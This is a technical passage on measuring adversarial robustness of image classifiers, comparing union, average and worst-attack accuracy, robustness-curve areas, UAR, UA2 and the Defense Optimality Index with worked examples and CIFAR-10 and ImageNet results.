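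Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to detect a badly run attack. Doubling the number of steps should not make it succeed more often. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget, attacks that use the gradient generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, but attacks that don't may need more than 100,000 queries. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should fall to zero when the budget is unlimited. They also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per input and checking that these succeed less often than the attack does. Testers should not rely only on the attack used in training, since a model may have learned to resist that attack without being robust to others under the same threat model.

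A tester can also raise an average by adding attacks that are weak by design. Adding three attacks that each leave S with 95% accuracy raises its average from 60% to 77.5%. Extra attacks can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged.

### Longer lists of attacks

Adding an attack can lower union accuracy but never raise it. If every attack breaks 10% of inputs and the failures are independent, union accuracy is 81% with two attacks, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Average accuracy is 90% in all three cases. A union accuracy of 35% over ten attacks therefore can't be compared with 60% over three, even if both tests used the same images.

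One extra attack can change the result. Laidlaw and colleagues compute union accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ℓ∞, ℓ2, pixel shifts and colour changes. They also test LPA, an attack that searches for changes that are small by a neural network's measure, but leave it out of the union. If they included it, a model's union accuracy could be no higher than its accuracy under LPA.

| CIFAR-10 model | Union, four attacks | Accuracy under LPA |
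|---|---|---|
| Trained on whichever attack gives the highest loss | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Manifold regularisation | 21.2% | 9.1% |
| PAT, similarity measured by the model itself | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, similarity measured by a separate network | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The first three models score almost the same on four attacks. With LPA included, none of the four models could score above 10%, and two could not score above about 2%. Their exact order would depend on which images fail.

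Averages also depend on the list of attacks, although adding an attack can raise or lower them. Unseen means are particularly hard to compare, because each model's list omits whatever that model trained on. Manifold regularisation, which penalises a network when random noise changes its internal activity, uses no attacks in training, so its unseen mean of 36.2% includes LPA. The first version of PAT has an unseen mean of 45.6%, which excludes LPA because PAT trains on that threat model. On the four attacks that both means include, manifold regularisation averages 42.9% and PAT 45.6%. With LPA included for both, the averages are 36.2% and 36.9%. Most of the published 9.4-point gap therefore comes from the different lists.

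Testers can reasonably leave out the training attacks when they want to measure how a model performs against new ones, but averages can only rank two models if both were tested on the same attacks. If testers publish the result for each input, others can recalculate union accuracy over the attacks that two studies share.

### Sampling error

Every accuracy measured on a sample of inputs has some random error. For a true accuracy p and n independent inputs, the standard error is

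$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy and 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about three points either way. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.5 points. The formula also applies to union accuracy, because the model either classifies an input correctly under every attack or doesn't.

An average over attacks is often a little more precise than a result from one attack. If S fails on the same inputs under all three attacks, the extra attacks add no information and the standard error remains 1.5 points. If the failures are unrelated, it falls to 0.9 points.

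When two defences are tested on the same inputs, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends mainly on how often they disagree. Suppose both have about 60% union accuracy on 1,000 inputs. Treating the results as separate samples gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference, but if the defences disagree on only 10% of inputs, the correct standard error is about 1.0 point. Readers can't make this correction from the two totals alone, because the totals don't show how often the defences disagree.

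#### The bias of a minimum

Worst-attack accuracy, which uses the same attack for the whole test set, also tends to be too low. It is the minimum of several estimates, and the lowest estimate is likely to be one that came out too low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 60% under each of three attacks, and the attacks succeed independently of each other, the lowest of the three measurements on 1,000 inputs will be about 1.3 points too low on average. With nine attacks the bias is about 2.3 points, rising to about 7 points if only 100 inputs are used. The bias is smaller if the attacks break mostly the same inputs.

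Union accuracy does not have this bias when the model and the attacks are deterministic. The minimum for each input is then over actual outcomes, and only the mean across inputs is an estimate.

Randomness in the defence brings the bias back and can make it much larger. Suppose a defence answers correctly 60% of the time on an input under each of two attacks, and the tester runs each attack five times. Taking the lower of the two results gives 48% on average, and taking the lowest of four gives 38%, although the true accuracy is 60% whichever attack the adversary uses. More runs per input reduce this error, but more inputs do not, because the error is in the same direction for all of them. The tester can also use one set of runs to choose the worst attack for each input and a fresh set to measure accuracy under that attack.

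### What a developer gains from each number

If a developer is judged by average accuracy over three attacks, one more point under any of them adds a third of a point to the score, so it makes sense to work on whichever attack is easiest to resist. Suppose the developer of T has time for one of two improvements. The first would raise accuracy under attacks 1 and 2 from 80% to 92%, and the second would raise accuracy under attack 3 from 10% to 30%. The first gives the higher average, 64.7% compared with 63.3%, but it doesn't raise union accuracy, which the second can raise from 10% to 30%.

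Dai and colleagues found that a change in training can have this effect unintentionally. They added a million synthetic images to PAT training on CIFAR-10. The average score rose to 69.14, higher than any model on their leaderboard, but the worst-case score hardly changed. Accuracy improved on most attack types, including ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and both JPEG attacks. It did not improve on elastic deformation, and it fell considerably on the other pixel-shifting attack and on colour changes. However, when they trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, the extra images improved both scores.

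Union accuracy can also be the same for defences that perform very differently under individual attacks. If a defence has 10% accuracy under all three attacks and always fails on the same inputs, its union accuracy is 10%, the same as T's, even though T withstands the first two attacks on 80% of inputs. A developer who cared only about union accuracy could let T's accuracy under those two attacks fall from 80% to 10% without lowering its score.

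Union accuracy also doesn't reward partial repairs. If two attacks succeed on an input, fixing one of the failures raises the score only if the other is fixed too. The quickest way to improve the score is therefore to work on inputs where only one attack succeeds. For a developer trying to raise the score, inputs with several weaknesses may never be worth the effort, even if fixing one of those weaknesses would help against many real adversaries.

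### The case for the average

The simplest argument for an average is that the tester may know how often each threat occurs. Wang and colleagues choose their weights on this basis. For photographs of house numbers, they give snow, blur and fog six times the weight of any other attack, to represent conditions a self-driving car might meet. If the weights match the real frequencies, the average is the accuracy a user can expect.

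But the paper gives no measured frequencies. Its attacks come from the framework in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which adjusts the fog or snow in each image to make the classifier fail. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their attacks had very little effect on classifiers, unlike the adjusted versions, so an average over adjusted fog does not estimate accuracy in bad weather. If the threat is a person, the frequencies may also change once the defence is in use.

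The second argument is that an average can still show progress when union accuracy is near zero. The ImageNet-100 results confirm this, but the progress may all be on attacks other than the ones keeping union accuracy low. Lowering the budgets is another solution. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of their 18 other attacks until most of them left a starting model with between 20% and 60% accuracy. This keeps the scores away from both extremes. It also makes the budgets, and so the difficulty of the test, depend on that model, which had already been trained against ℓ∞.

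Averages are easier to justify when the attacks stand for others that nobody has thought of yet. Kang and colleagues argue that adversaries do not keep using the attacks that a defence was trained on. For example, online advertisers alter the pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. Their benchmark averages a normalised score over six attacks: ℓ1 noise, elastic deformation, JPEG changes, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. They advise developers not to train on any of the six, because the score would then no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks. They also say the six are not exhaustive.

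In their results, this average shows when a defence has become too specialised. When they increased the budget for ℓ∞ training eightfold, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the six held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The best average for any of the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 models was 50.7, from a model that scored 88.5 against the ℓ2 attacks it had trained on.

The statistical case for the average is that a sample can estimate a mean better than a minimum. If the held-out attacks were a random sample of all the attacks a model might face, the model's average accuracy against them would estimate its accuracy under a typical new attack. The lowest accuracy in the sample would only be an upper limit on the lowest overall, since accuracy could be lower under an untested attack.

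But researchers don't choose attacks at random, and they usually have only a few. The first PAT model in the CIFAR-10 table has 30.2%, 34.9%, 46.4% and 71.0% accuracy under the four attacks averaged in its unseen mean. Even if these attacks were a random sample, the mean of 45.6% would have a standard error of about 9 points as an estimate of average accuracy under new attacks, however many images the tester used.

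## Area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget

The summaries so far use one budget for each column of the results table. A tester can instead measure accuracy at many budgets and report the area under the resulting curve. The tester then doesn't have to choose a single budget, but still has to decide where the curve should end and how to combine the curves for different kinds of attack.

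### The robustness curve

For each input i, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. An input that the model gets wrong without any change has $d_i=0$. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs for which this distance is greater than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The robustness curve is the plot of ρ against ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and never rises.

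*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing accuracy at a single budget with such curves. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three recent conferences, 12 gave results for a single budget and only five covered the range of budgets extensively.

Testers can measure the curve with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model. Each attack records a distance for every input, so one run gives the whole curve. The recorded distance may be larger than the true $d_i$ but never smaller, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. AutoAttack works at one fixed budget, so testers have to repeat it for each point on the curve.

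If there are several attacks, then for each input the tester can keep the smallest distance that any of them found. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, builds its reference curve this way and scores each attack by the difference between the area under the attack's curve and the area under the reference curve.

Scionis and colleagues use a rescaled version of this score to compare their ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 models not used to design the ensembles. Their largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack in 35 of 39 combinations of model and distance when measured by area, but in only 28 at the usual budgets. The choice between one budget and the whole curve therefore affects comparisons of attacks as well as defences. Some of the difference may arise because they ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where a curve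 falls steeply and then levels off, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

### The area is an average distance

The area under the curve up to a limit E is

$$\int_0^E \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\int_0^E \mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\min(d_i,E).$$

Each input adds to the curve until ε reaches $d_i$ and adds nothing after that, so it contributes $d_i$ to the area, or E if it is still correctly classified at the limit.

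Suppose four inputs have distances of 0, 2, 5 and 9, and the limit is 6. The last distance is capped at 6, so the mean is (0 + 2 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 3.25. Accuracy is 75% up to a budget of 2, 50% from 2 to 5, and 25% from 5 to 6, so the area under the curve is also 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 3.25. Dividing by the limit gives 54%, the average accuracy up to that limit.

With several attacks, the area depends on when the tester takes the minimum. Suppose one attack needs a change of 3 to fool the model on one input and 7 on another, while a second attack needs 6 and 2 on the same inputs. With a budget limit of 8, the separate areas are 5 and 4, and their average is 4.5. If the tester first takes the smaller change for each input, the changes are 3 and 2, and the area is 2.5.

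The area under this combined curve takes the worst case over attacks and averages over budgets. If a model fails under one attack on an input, resisting another attack on that input does not make up for it. Surviving large changes on some inputs can, however, make up for failing under small changes on others. Dividing the area by E gives the model's accuracy against an adversary who picks the best attack for each input and whose budget is equally likely to be anything between 0 and E. A similar identity holds when the budget is a number of attempts and $d_i$ is the number of the first successful attempt.

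For the same number of inputs, the standard error of the normalised area is never larger than that of a single-budget accuracy with the same value, because each input contributes a value between 0 and E to the area. The standard error is smaller if many inputs fail at intermediate budgets.

### Curves that cross

If one model's curve is above another's at every budget, its area is larger whatever the limit. If the curves cross, which model has the larger area can depend on the limit.

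Suppose model A has 90% accuracy up to ε = 4 and 0% beyond it, while model B has 50% accuracy up to ε = 8 and 0% beyond it.

| Limit E | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

A has the larger area with any limit below 7.2, and B with any limit above it. The limit should not be confused with the adversary's budget. An adversary with a budget of 6 defeats A on every input and B on only half of them, yet A has the larger area up to 6 because it is more accurate below 4, which is two thirds of that range. If the tester knows the adversary's budget, accuracy at that budget is the better measure.

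Curves measured on real models also cross. Risse and colleagues measured the errors of several CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives the corresponding accuracies for four training methods. The last column is each curve's average accuracy between 1/255 and 8/255, calculated by joining the three points with straight lines.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
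| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% | 31.6% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% | 41.4% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% | 35.5% |
| Margin regularisation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% | 25.4% |

Adversarial training is best at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest. It ranks third by average accuracy, but three budgets are too few to be sure of this order. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the true average could be anywhere from 18.3% to 44.9% for adversarial training and from 33.9% to 49.0% for the robust loss.

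Risse and colleagues also prove that adding more budgets does not solve the problem in general. For any two disjoint sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has lower error at every budget in the second. This is possible because a robustness curve only has to fall as the budget grows, so two curves can cross as often as needed.

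Scionis and colleagues studied how much the choice of attack budget affects the ranking of published defences. They tested 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with 1,000 images for each combination of model and distance. They used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

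These figures probably overstate the problem for someone interested in budgets near the usual ones. At very small budgets the ranking is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones no model classifies many images correctly. At both extremes, small differences in accuracy can move a model several places, and an accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget, so most of the ranking changes under ℓ∞ must have occurred at smaller budgets. Even so, a ranking at one budget doesn't show how models rank across the whole curve.

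#### Where to stop

A sensible limit on the attack budget depends on the images. Once a change is large enough to remove the object from an image, it is no longer useful for the model to give the same answer, so any area beyond that point is meaningless. Risse and colleagues argue that the choice of scale must account for the dataset, and they know of no stated reasons for the customary budgets.

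Stopping exactly at the budget used in training is also risky. For models trained at ε = 0.1 on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the curve change at about 0.1. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, in which training moves the model's decision boundary only just past the tested budget. Neither an area that ends at 0.1 nor the accuracy at 0.1 would show this.

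### The mean, the median and easy inputs

As the limit grows, the area approaches the mean of the distances, and a few inputs with large distances can then dominate it. Suppose one model fails at a distance of 1 on nine images and at 20 on the tenth, while another fails at 2.5 on all ten. The means are 2.9 and 2.5, so the first model ranks higher, although at a budget of 2 it has 10% accuracy and the other has 100%. With a limit of 5, the areas are 1.4 and 2.5.

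With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has 10% accuracy at every attack budget. Its area up to a budget limit E is therefore 0.1E, which grows without bound as E increases. Dividing the area by E gives a score of 10% for any limit.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found a closely related problem in research on certified robustness. Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer. If p is above one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

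$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This guaranteed distance is the certified radius. The average certified radius counts misclassified inputs as zero, so it equals the whole area under the curve of certified accuracy.

Testers estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, and more copies allow a larger guaranteed radius. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough copies, a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius. On data with two equally common classes, they compare such a constant classifier with one that gets 90% of the noisy copies right for every input. With 50 copies per input, the constant classifier has an average radius of 0.565, against 0.544 for the other. With 100 copies the figures are 0.750 and 0.756,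 and with 200 they are 0.913 and 0.909. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the larger average radius, though it is wrong on half of the data.

With the 100,000 copies that testers normally use, no radius can exceed about 3.8σ, but easy inputs still dominate the average radius. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Sun and colleagues found that newer methods with higher average radii than plain training on noisy images did better on easy CIFAR-10 inputs but worse on hard ones. To test whether this pattern raises the average radius, they modified plain training to discard hard inputs and concentrate on easy ones, and reached the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10. They recommend publishing the distribution of p instead of the average.

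Part of this problem is specific to randomised smoothing, because its formula for the certified radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. Distances found by attacks do not follow that formula. But any uncapped mean still increases with extra distance on inputs that are already hard to attack, which is a good reason to cap the distance.

The median avoids the influence of extreme distances in a different way. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, score a model by its half-distortion, the size of change that halves its initial accuracy. This is the median distance among the inputs that the model first classifies correctly. They assume that accuracy falls exponentially, so that

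$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\rho(0)\,e^{-\lambda\varepsilon},\qquad D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The formula fitted their measured curves closely, with an average R² of 99%.

The half-distortion is measured relative to each model's own accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it does not depend on that accuracy. In the earlier example, it is 4 for A and 8 for B, so B scores twice as high even though it is wrong on half of the unaltered inputs. Maho and colleagues separate the two measures deliberately and report ordinary accuracy alongside the half-distortion. In their tests of 16 ImageNet models, AlexNet had the lowest accuracy, 56.8%, but tied for third place on half-distortion under a gradient-based attack. Under the exponential formula, the full area is $\rho(0)D_{1/2}/\ln 2$, which would rank AlexNet about ninth.

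The median also doesn't reflect how widely the distances spread around it. If just under half of the inputs a model classifies correctly fail under a tiny change and the rest fail just beyond 4, its half-distortion is about 4, the same as A's, but at a budget of 1 it has lost almost half of its accuracy while A has lost none.

### Comparing each curve with a specialised model

Areas for different threat models have different units, so a tester can't average them directly. Even after dividing each by its own limit, an attack that is hard for every model will lower everyone's average. The score of Kang and colleagues, called UAR, deals with this by comparing the tested model with models trained against the attack in question. The tester calculates it in four steps:

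1. Choose six sizes, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$, for attack A.
2. At each size, find the best accuracy that adversarial training against A can achieve with a standard network. Kang and colleagues call this ATA and publish the values, so that other testers need not repeat the training.
3. Measure the accuracy of the tested model M at the same six sizes.
4. Add up each set of accuracies and divide:

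$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

In their 2019 announcement of the method, Kang and colleagues interpret a score near 100 to mean that a defence performs about as well as one with prior knowledge of the attack.

Adding the accuracies before dividing makes the score more stable. Suppose a model has accuracies of 60%, 30% and 2% at three attack sizes, where the specialised models have 80%, 60% and 1%. The sums are 92 and 141, so the score is 65. Averaging the ratios at each size (75, 50 and 200) would instead give a score of 108, because the model is one percentage point ahead at the largest size. Dai and colleagues average the ratios.

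The sum resembles an area, but it gives small budgets more weight. For ℓ∞, the six sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, so each doubling counts equally and half of the sizes lie in the lowest eighth of the range. In the earlier example, A and B have equal areas up to a budget of 7.2, but across budgets of 0.9, 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2, A's average accuracy is 67.5% and B's is 50%.

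Kang and colleagues matched the sizes for the other attacks to those for ℓ∞. For Gabor noise, they calculated the specialised accuracy at ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200, each double the last, and kept the six whose accuracies were closest to the six for ℓ∞. The steps are therefore about equally difficult for every attack, at least for adversarially trained models. A narrower range can be misleading. One model trained against ℓ2 seemed to resist elastic deformation well at small sizes, but tests at larger sizes showed that its robustness to ℓ2 did not carry over.

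Kang and colleagues' final score is the mean UAR over six attacks, so it averages over both budgets and attacks.

A 2023 revision of the paper replaced UAR with a simpler score, UA2. It is the plain mean of a model's accuracies under eight attacks, each at one size:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,M).$$

Kang and colleagues dropped both the sum over sizes and the comparison with specialised models. They also removed the ℓ1 noise and fog attacks and added four new ones. The score has low, medium and high versions. They mainly report the medium one, after checking with human participants that changes of that size leave the content of the images recognisable.

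UA2 is easier to calculate and interpret, but it again requires choosing a single budget. The easier attacks also contribute most of the score. One adversarially trained model has a UA2 of 22.3%, and two of the eight attacks account for nearly half of it. The model's accuracy was 47.9% under one attack and 2.5% under another, and the score no longer shows how much of that difference is due to the attacks themselves.

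### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues compare each model with the best results in a pool of existing models, so they do not need to train specialised models. For every image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved against their attack ensemble. These distances form the defence frontier, which is the curve of an imaginary model that matches the best one on each image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

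Suppose the pool contains two models and the test uses two images. Model X fails at distances of 2 and 6, and model Y at 5 and 1. The frontier distances are 5 and 6, with a mean of 5.5. X has a mean of 4 and a DOI of 73%, while Y has a mean of 3 and a DOI of 55%. Neither reaches 100%, because each is worse than the other on one image. The same is true of real models, whose best CIFAR-10 scores ranged from 72.2% under ℓ0 to 87.7% under ℓ∞.

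Both areas run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. At that point, every model in the pool has failed on every image, so no distance is larger than the limit and the cap never applies. The index is therefore a ratio of two uncapped means:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_g d_i(g)},$$

where g runs over the models in the pool. This has two consequences.

A few images with very large distances can raise a model's DOI considerably, as in the example with ten images. The index does not require a choice of ε, but it gives equal weight to all budgets up to the largest that any model withstood on any image. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show whether a model is robust to small changes or to large ones, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

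When models are ranked under one distance, the pool affects their scores but not their order. Suppose a third model joins the pool and fails at distances of 10 and 0. The frontier distances become 10 and 6, and the scores of X and Y fall to 50% and 37.5%. X still leads because both scores have the same denominator. Scionis and colleagues list dependence on the pool as a limitation and have published a fixed pool for others to use.

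The index's dependence on which models are compared matters more if someone averages it over several distances. Suppose one model scores 80% under ℓ2 and 40% under ℓ∞, and another scores 50% and 66%. The first model's average is higher, at 60% against 58%. If adding a new model doubles the area under the ℓ2 frontier, both models' ℓ2 scores halve. Their averages become 40% and 45.5%, so the order reverses although neither model has changed. Scionis and colleagues publish a separate ranking for each distance and do not average them.

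The DOI also depends on how thoroughly the attacks search. More search can only reduce a model's area, but it can raise the model's DOI if the frontier shrinks faster. One CIFAR-10 model's DOI under ℓ0 rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the limit on computation tripled. Even so, the models ranked in the same order at all three limits in six of the eight combinations of dataset and distance.

### One curve for several distances

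The same models can rank differently on the curves for different distances. Risse and colleagues compared a model trained against ℓ2 attacks with one designed to resist attacks under several distances. At typical budgets, the ℓ2-trained model was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and less robust to ℓ2 attacks. A single score for an adversary who can use either distance requires combining the curves.

The following method is a suggestion and does not come from the papers discussed so far. Choose a reference budget $\varepsilon_k$ for each threat model k, and multiply all of these budgets by a common factor t. At t = 1 the adversary has the reference budgets, and at t = 2 it has twice as much of each. If $d_{i,k}$ is the smallest change of type k that breaks input i, the smallest factor that breaks the input is

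$$t_i=\min_k \frac{d_{i,k}}{\varepsilon_k}.$$

Plotting the share of inputs with $t_i>t$ against $t$ gives a union curve. Its height at $t=1$ is the union accuracy at the reference budgets, where an input with $t_i=1$ counts as broken. The area under the curve from 0 to $T$ is the mean of $\min(t_i,T)$. The factor $t$ has no unit, so pixel distances and elastic deformations can share one scale.

The next table applies this to three invented images, with the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

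| Image | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | Multiples of the reference budgets | Smallest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.60 | 4/255 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 12/255 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.70 | 16/255 | 1.25, 1.4, 2.0 | 1.25 |

With a limit of T = 2, the area under the union curve is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.25)/3 = 0.75. The separate areas are 1.08 for ℓ1, 1.37 for ℓ2 and 1.33 for ℓ∞, and their average is 1.26. The average is higher because image 1's resistance to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes raises it, even though an adversary could use an ℓ∞ change instead.

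Averaging separate areas can also hide large differences between defences. Suppose defence V breaks on one image at a factor of 2 under both of two threat models, and on another image at 0.2 under both. Defence W breaks on one image at 2 and 0.2, and on the other at 0.2 and 2. Both defences have an area of 1.1 under each threat model, but the area under the union curve is 1.1 for V and 0.2 for W. These are the two extremes, since for separate areas $A_k$ the area under the union curve must satisfy

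$$\max\Big(0,\ T-\sum_k (T-A_k)\Big)\ \le\ \text{union area}\ \le\ \min_k A_k.$$

The bounds have the same form as those for union accuracy. To calculate the exact value, a tester needs the distance for every input under every threat model. Minimum-norm attacks record these distances, so combining the curves requires no further attacks.

The result depends on the reference budgets, which set how much of one kind of change counts as equal to a given amount of another. If the ℓ∞ budget in the example were 4/255, the smallest factor for image 1 would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the area from 0.75 to 0.92. Using a common factor also assumes that doubling every budget makes every attack harder to resist by a similar amount, which may be false for elastic deformation and ℓ1 noise, for example.

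Alternatively, a tester could use the six attack sizes that Kang and colleagues matched by difficulty, record the first of these six steps at which any attack breaks each input, and plot the share of inputs that survive each step. This would replace the assumption about doubling with one about adversarially trained models, because their accuracies define the steps.

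## Defences that rank high on one summary and low on another

### Three CIFAR-10 models

Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested swap order when the summary is the worst attack instead of the average. The table shows both, along with a third model that beats them on both summaries. The labels come from their paper, and the budgets are the usual ones for CIFAR-10. Each accuracy comes from their largest attack ensemble, which makes up to 12,000 passes through the model per image.

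| Model | Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Average | Worst-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 10.4% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% | 43.6% |

Scionis and colleagues publish the separate accuracies, and the last two columns are calculated from them. C19 leads C9 by 4.4 points on average accuracy but trails it by 25.6 points on worst-attack accuracy. C11 beats both models on both summaries, so the summaries can agree.

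Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is at most about 1.8 points when the models are treated as separate samples. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, gives the same order on each summary. The averages are 50.1% for C19 and 45.2% for C9, and the worst-attack accuracies are 11.3% and 35.5%, respectively.

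C19's lead on the average depends on the weights. C9 overtakes C19 once ℓ1 has more than 42% of the weight, if ℓ2 and ℓ∞ share the rest equally. Leaving ℓ2 out of the average reduces C19's lead to about one point.

The published accuracies don't determine which model has the higher union accuracy, which could be anywhere from 0% to 10.4% for C19 and from 0% to 36.0% for C9. But C9 would do worse than C19 only if ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks broke more than 70% of the images on which C9 withstands every ℓ∞ attack, which seems unlikely. C9 comes from the paper by Maini, Wong and Kolter, who measured 47.0% union accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model, one point below its lowest separate accuracy. C9 can't reach 47.0% at these budgets, because its ℓ∞ accuracy is only 36.0%. But if its failures overlap to a similar extent, its union accuracy is about 35%.

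#### Differences other than the training attacks

C19 and C9 differ in architecture and training data as well as in the attacks they were trained on, so comparing them can't show that training on all three distances lowers the average. C19 comes from a 2023 paper about adversarial training with images from diffusion models, and C9 comes from a 2020 paper about training on several distances.

C18, another model trained against ℓ∞, scores below C9 on both summaries, with an average of 38.3% and a worst-attack accuracy of 4.7%. Training against ℓ∞ is therefore not enough to make the summaries disagree. They disagree about C19 because its average is 11.2 points higher than C18's, which puts it above C9, but its accuracy under ℓ1, the worst attack for both C18 and C19, is only 5.7 points higher, which leaves it below C9.

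C10 and C11 make a cleaner comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks (a small standard design) from the same paper. C10 was trained against ℓ∞ attacks and C11 against ℓ2 attacks. C10's accuracy is 13.4 points higher under ℓ∞, but C11's is 39.2 points higher under ℓ1 and 11.8 points higher under ℓ2. C10 has an average of 42.4% and a worst-attack accuracy of 4.4%, and C11 is higher on both. C5 and C18, which come from a single software library, show the same pattern. C5, trained against ℓ2, has an average of 42.5% and a worst-attack accuracy of 27.1%, both higher than C18's.

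### How often the two summaries disagree

Three of the 20 CIFAR-10 models have less than 10% accuracy under all three distances. The other 17 form 136 pairs, and in 41 of those pairs the model with the higher average accuracy has the lower worst-attack accuracy. C19 ranks third on average accuracy but tenth on worst-attack accuracy. C9 moves from eleventh on average accuracy to second on worst-attack accuracy, and C1, which was trained against ℓ∞, moves from sixteenth to seventh.

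On ImageNet, average accuracy and worst-attack accuracy rank the ten models almost identically. Only three of the 45 pairs change order, and the models in each of those pairs are within two points of each other in worst-attack accuracy. All ten models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the same five lead under each distance. A model that does well under one distance therefore tends to do well under the others, and the choice of summary hardly matters. On CIFAR-10, the three models with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy all have less than 11% accuracy under ℓ1. Their high ℓ∞ accuracy makes up for their low ℓ1 accuracy in the average but not in the worst-attack accuracy.

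A small gap between average and worst-attack accuracy would also suggest that the choice of summary matters little. *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 11.2 points over ten CIFAR-10 models, but this figure deserves little weight because the paper has no table of each model's accuracy under the different distances, takes its ℓ∞ accuracies from a public leaderboard, and gives the gap as 23.5 points in its abstract. Scionis and colleagues tested six CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞, which come from five of the same source papers as *Auto-ART*'s models and have gaps of 33 to 39 points. *Auto-ART*'s use of ℓ1 budgets of at most 10 may explain some of the difference.

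### The same models by area

Defences also change rank when they are compared by the area under the robustness curve. The next table gives each model's Defense Optimality Index, which is the area under its curve as a percentage of the area under the best curve that a pool of models achieves together. The means are again arithmetic. C8 is a fourth model from the same pool and was trained against ℓ1 attacks.

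| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | 36.3 | 28.0 | 59.5 | 83.7 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| C9 | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| C11 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 66.9 | 62.7 |
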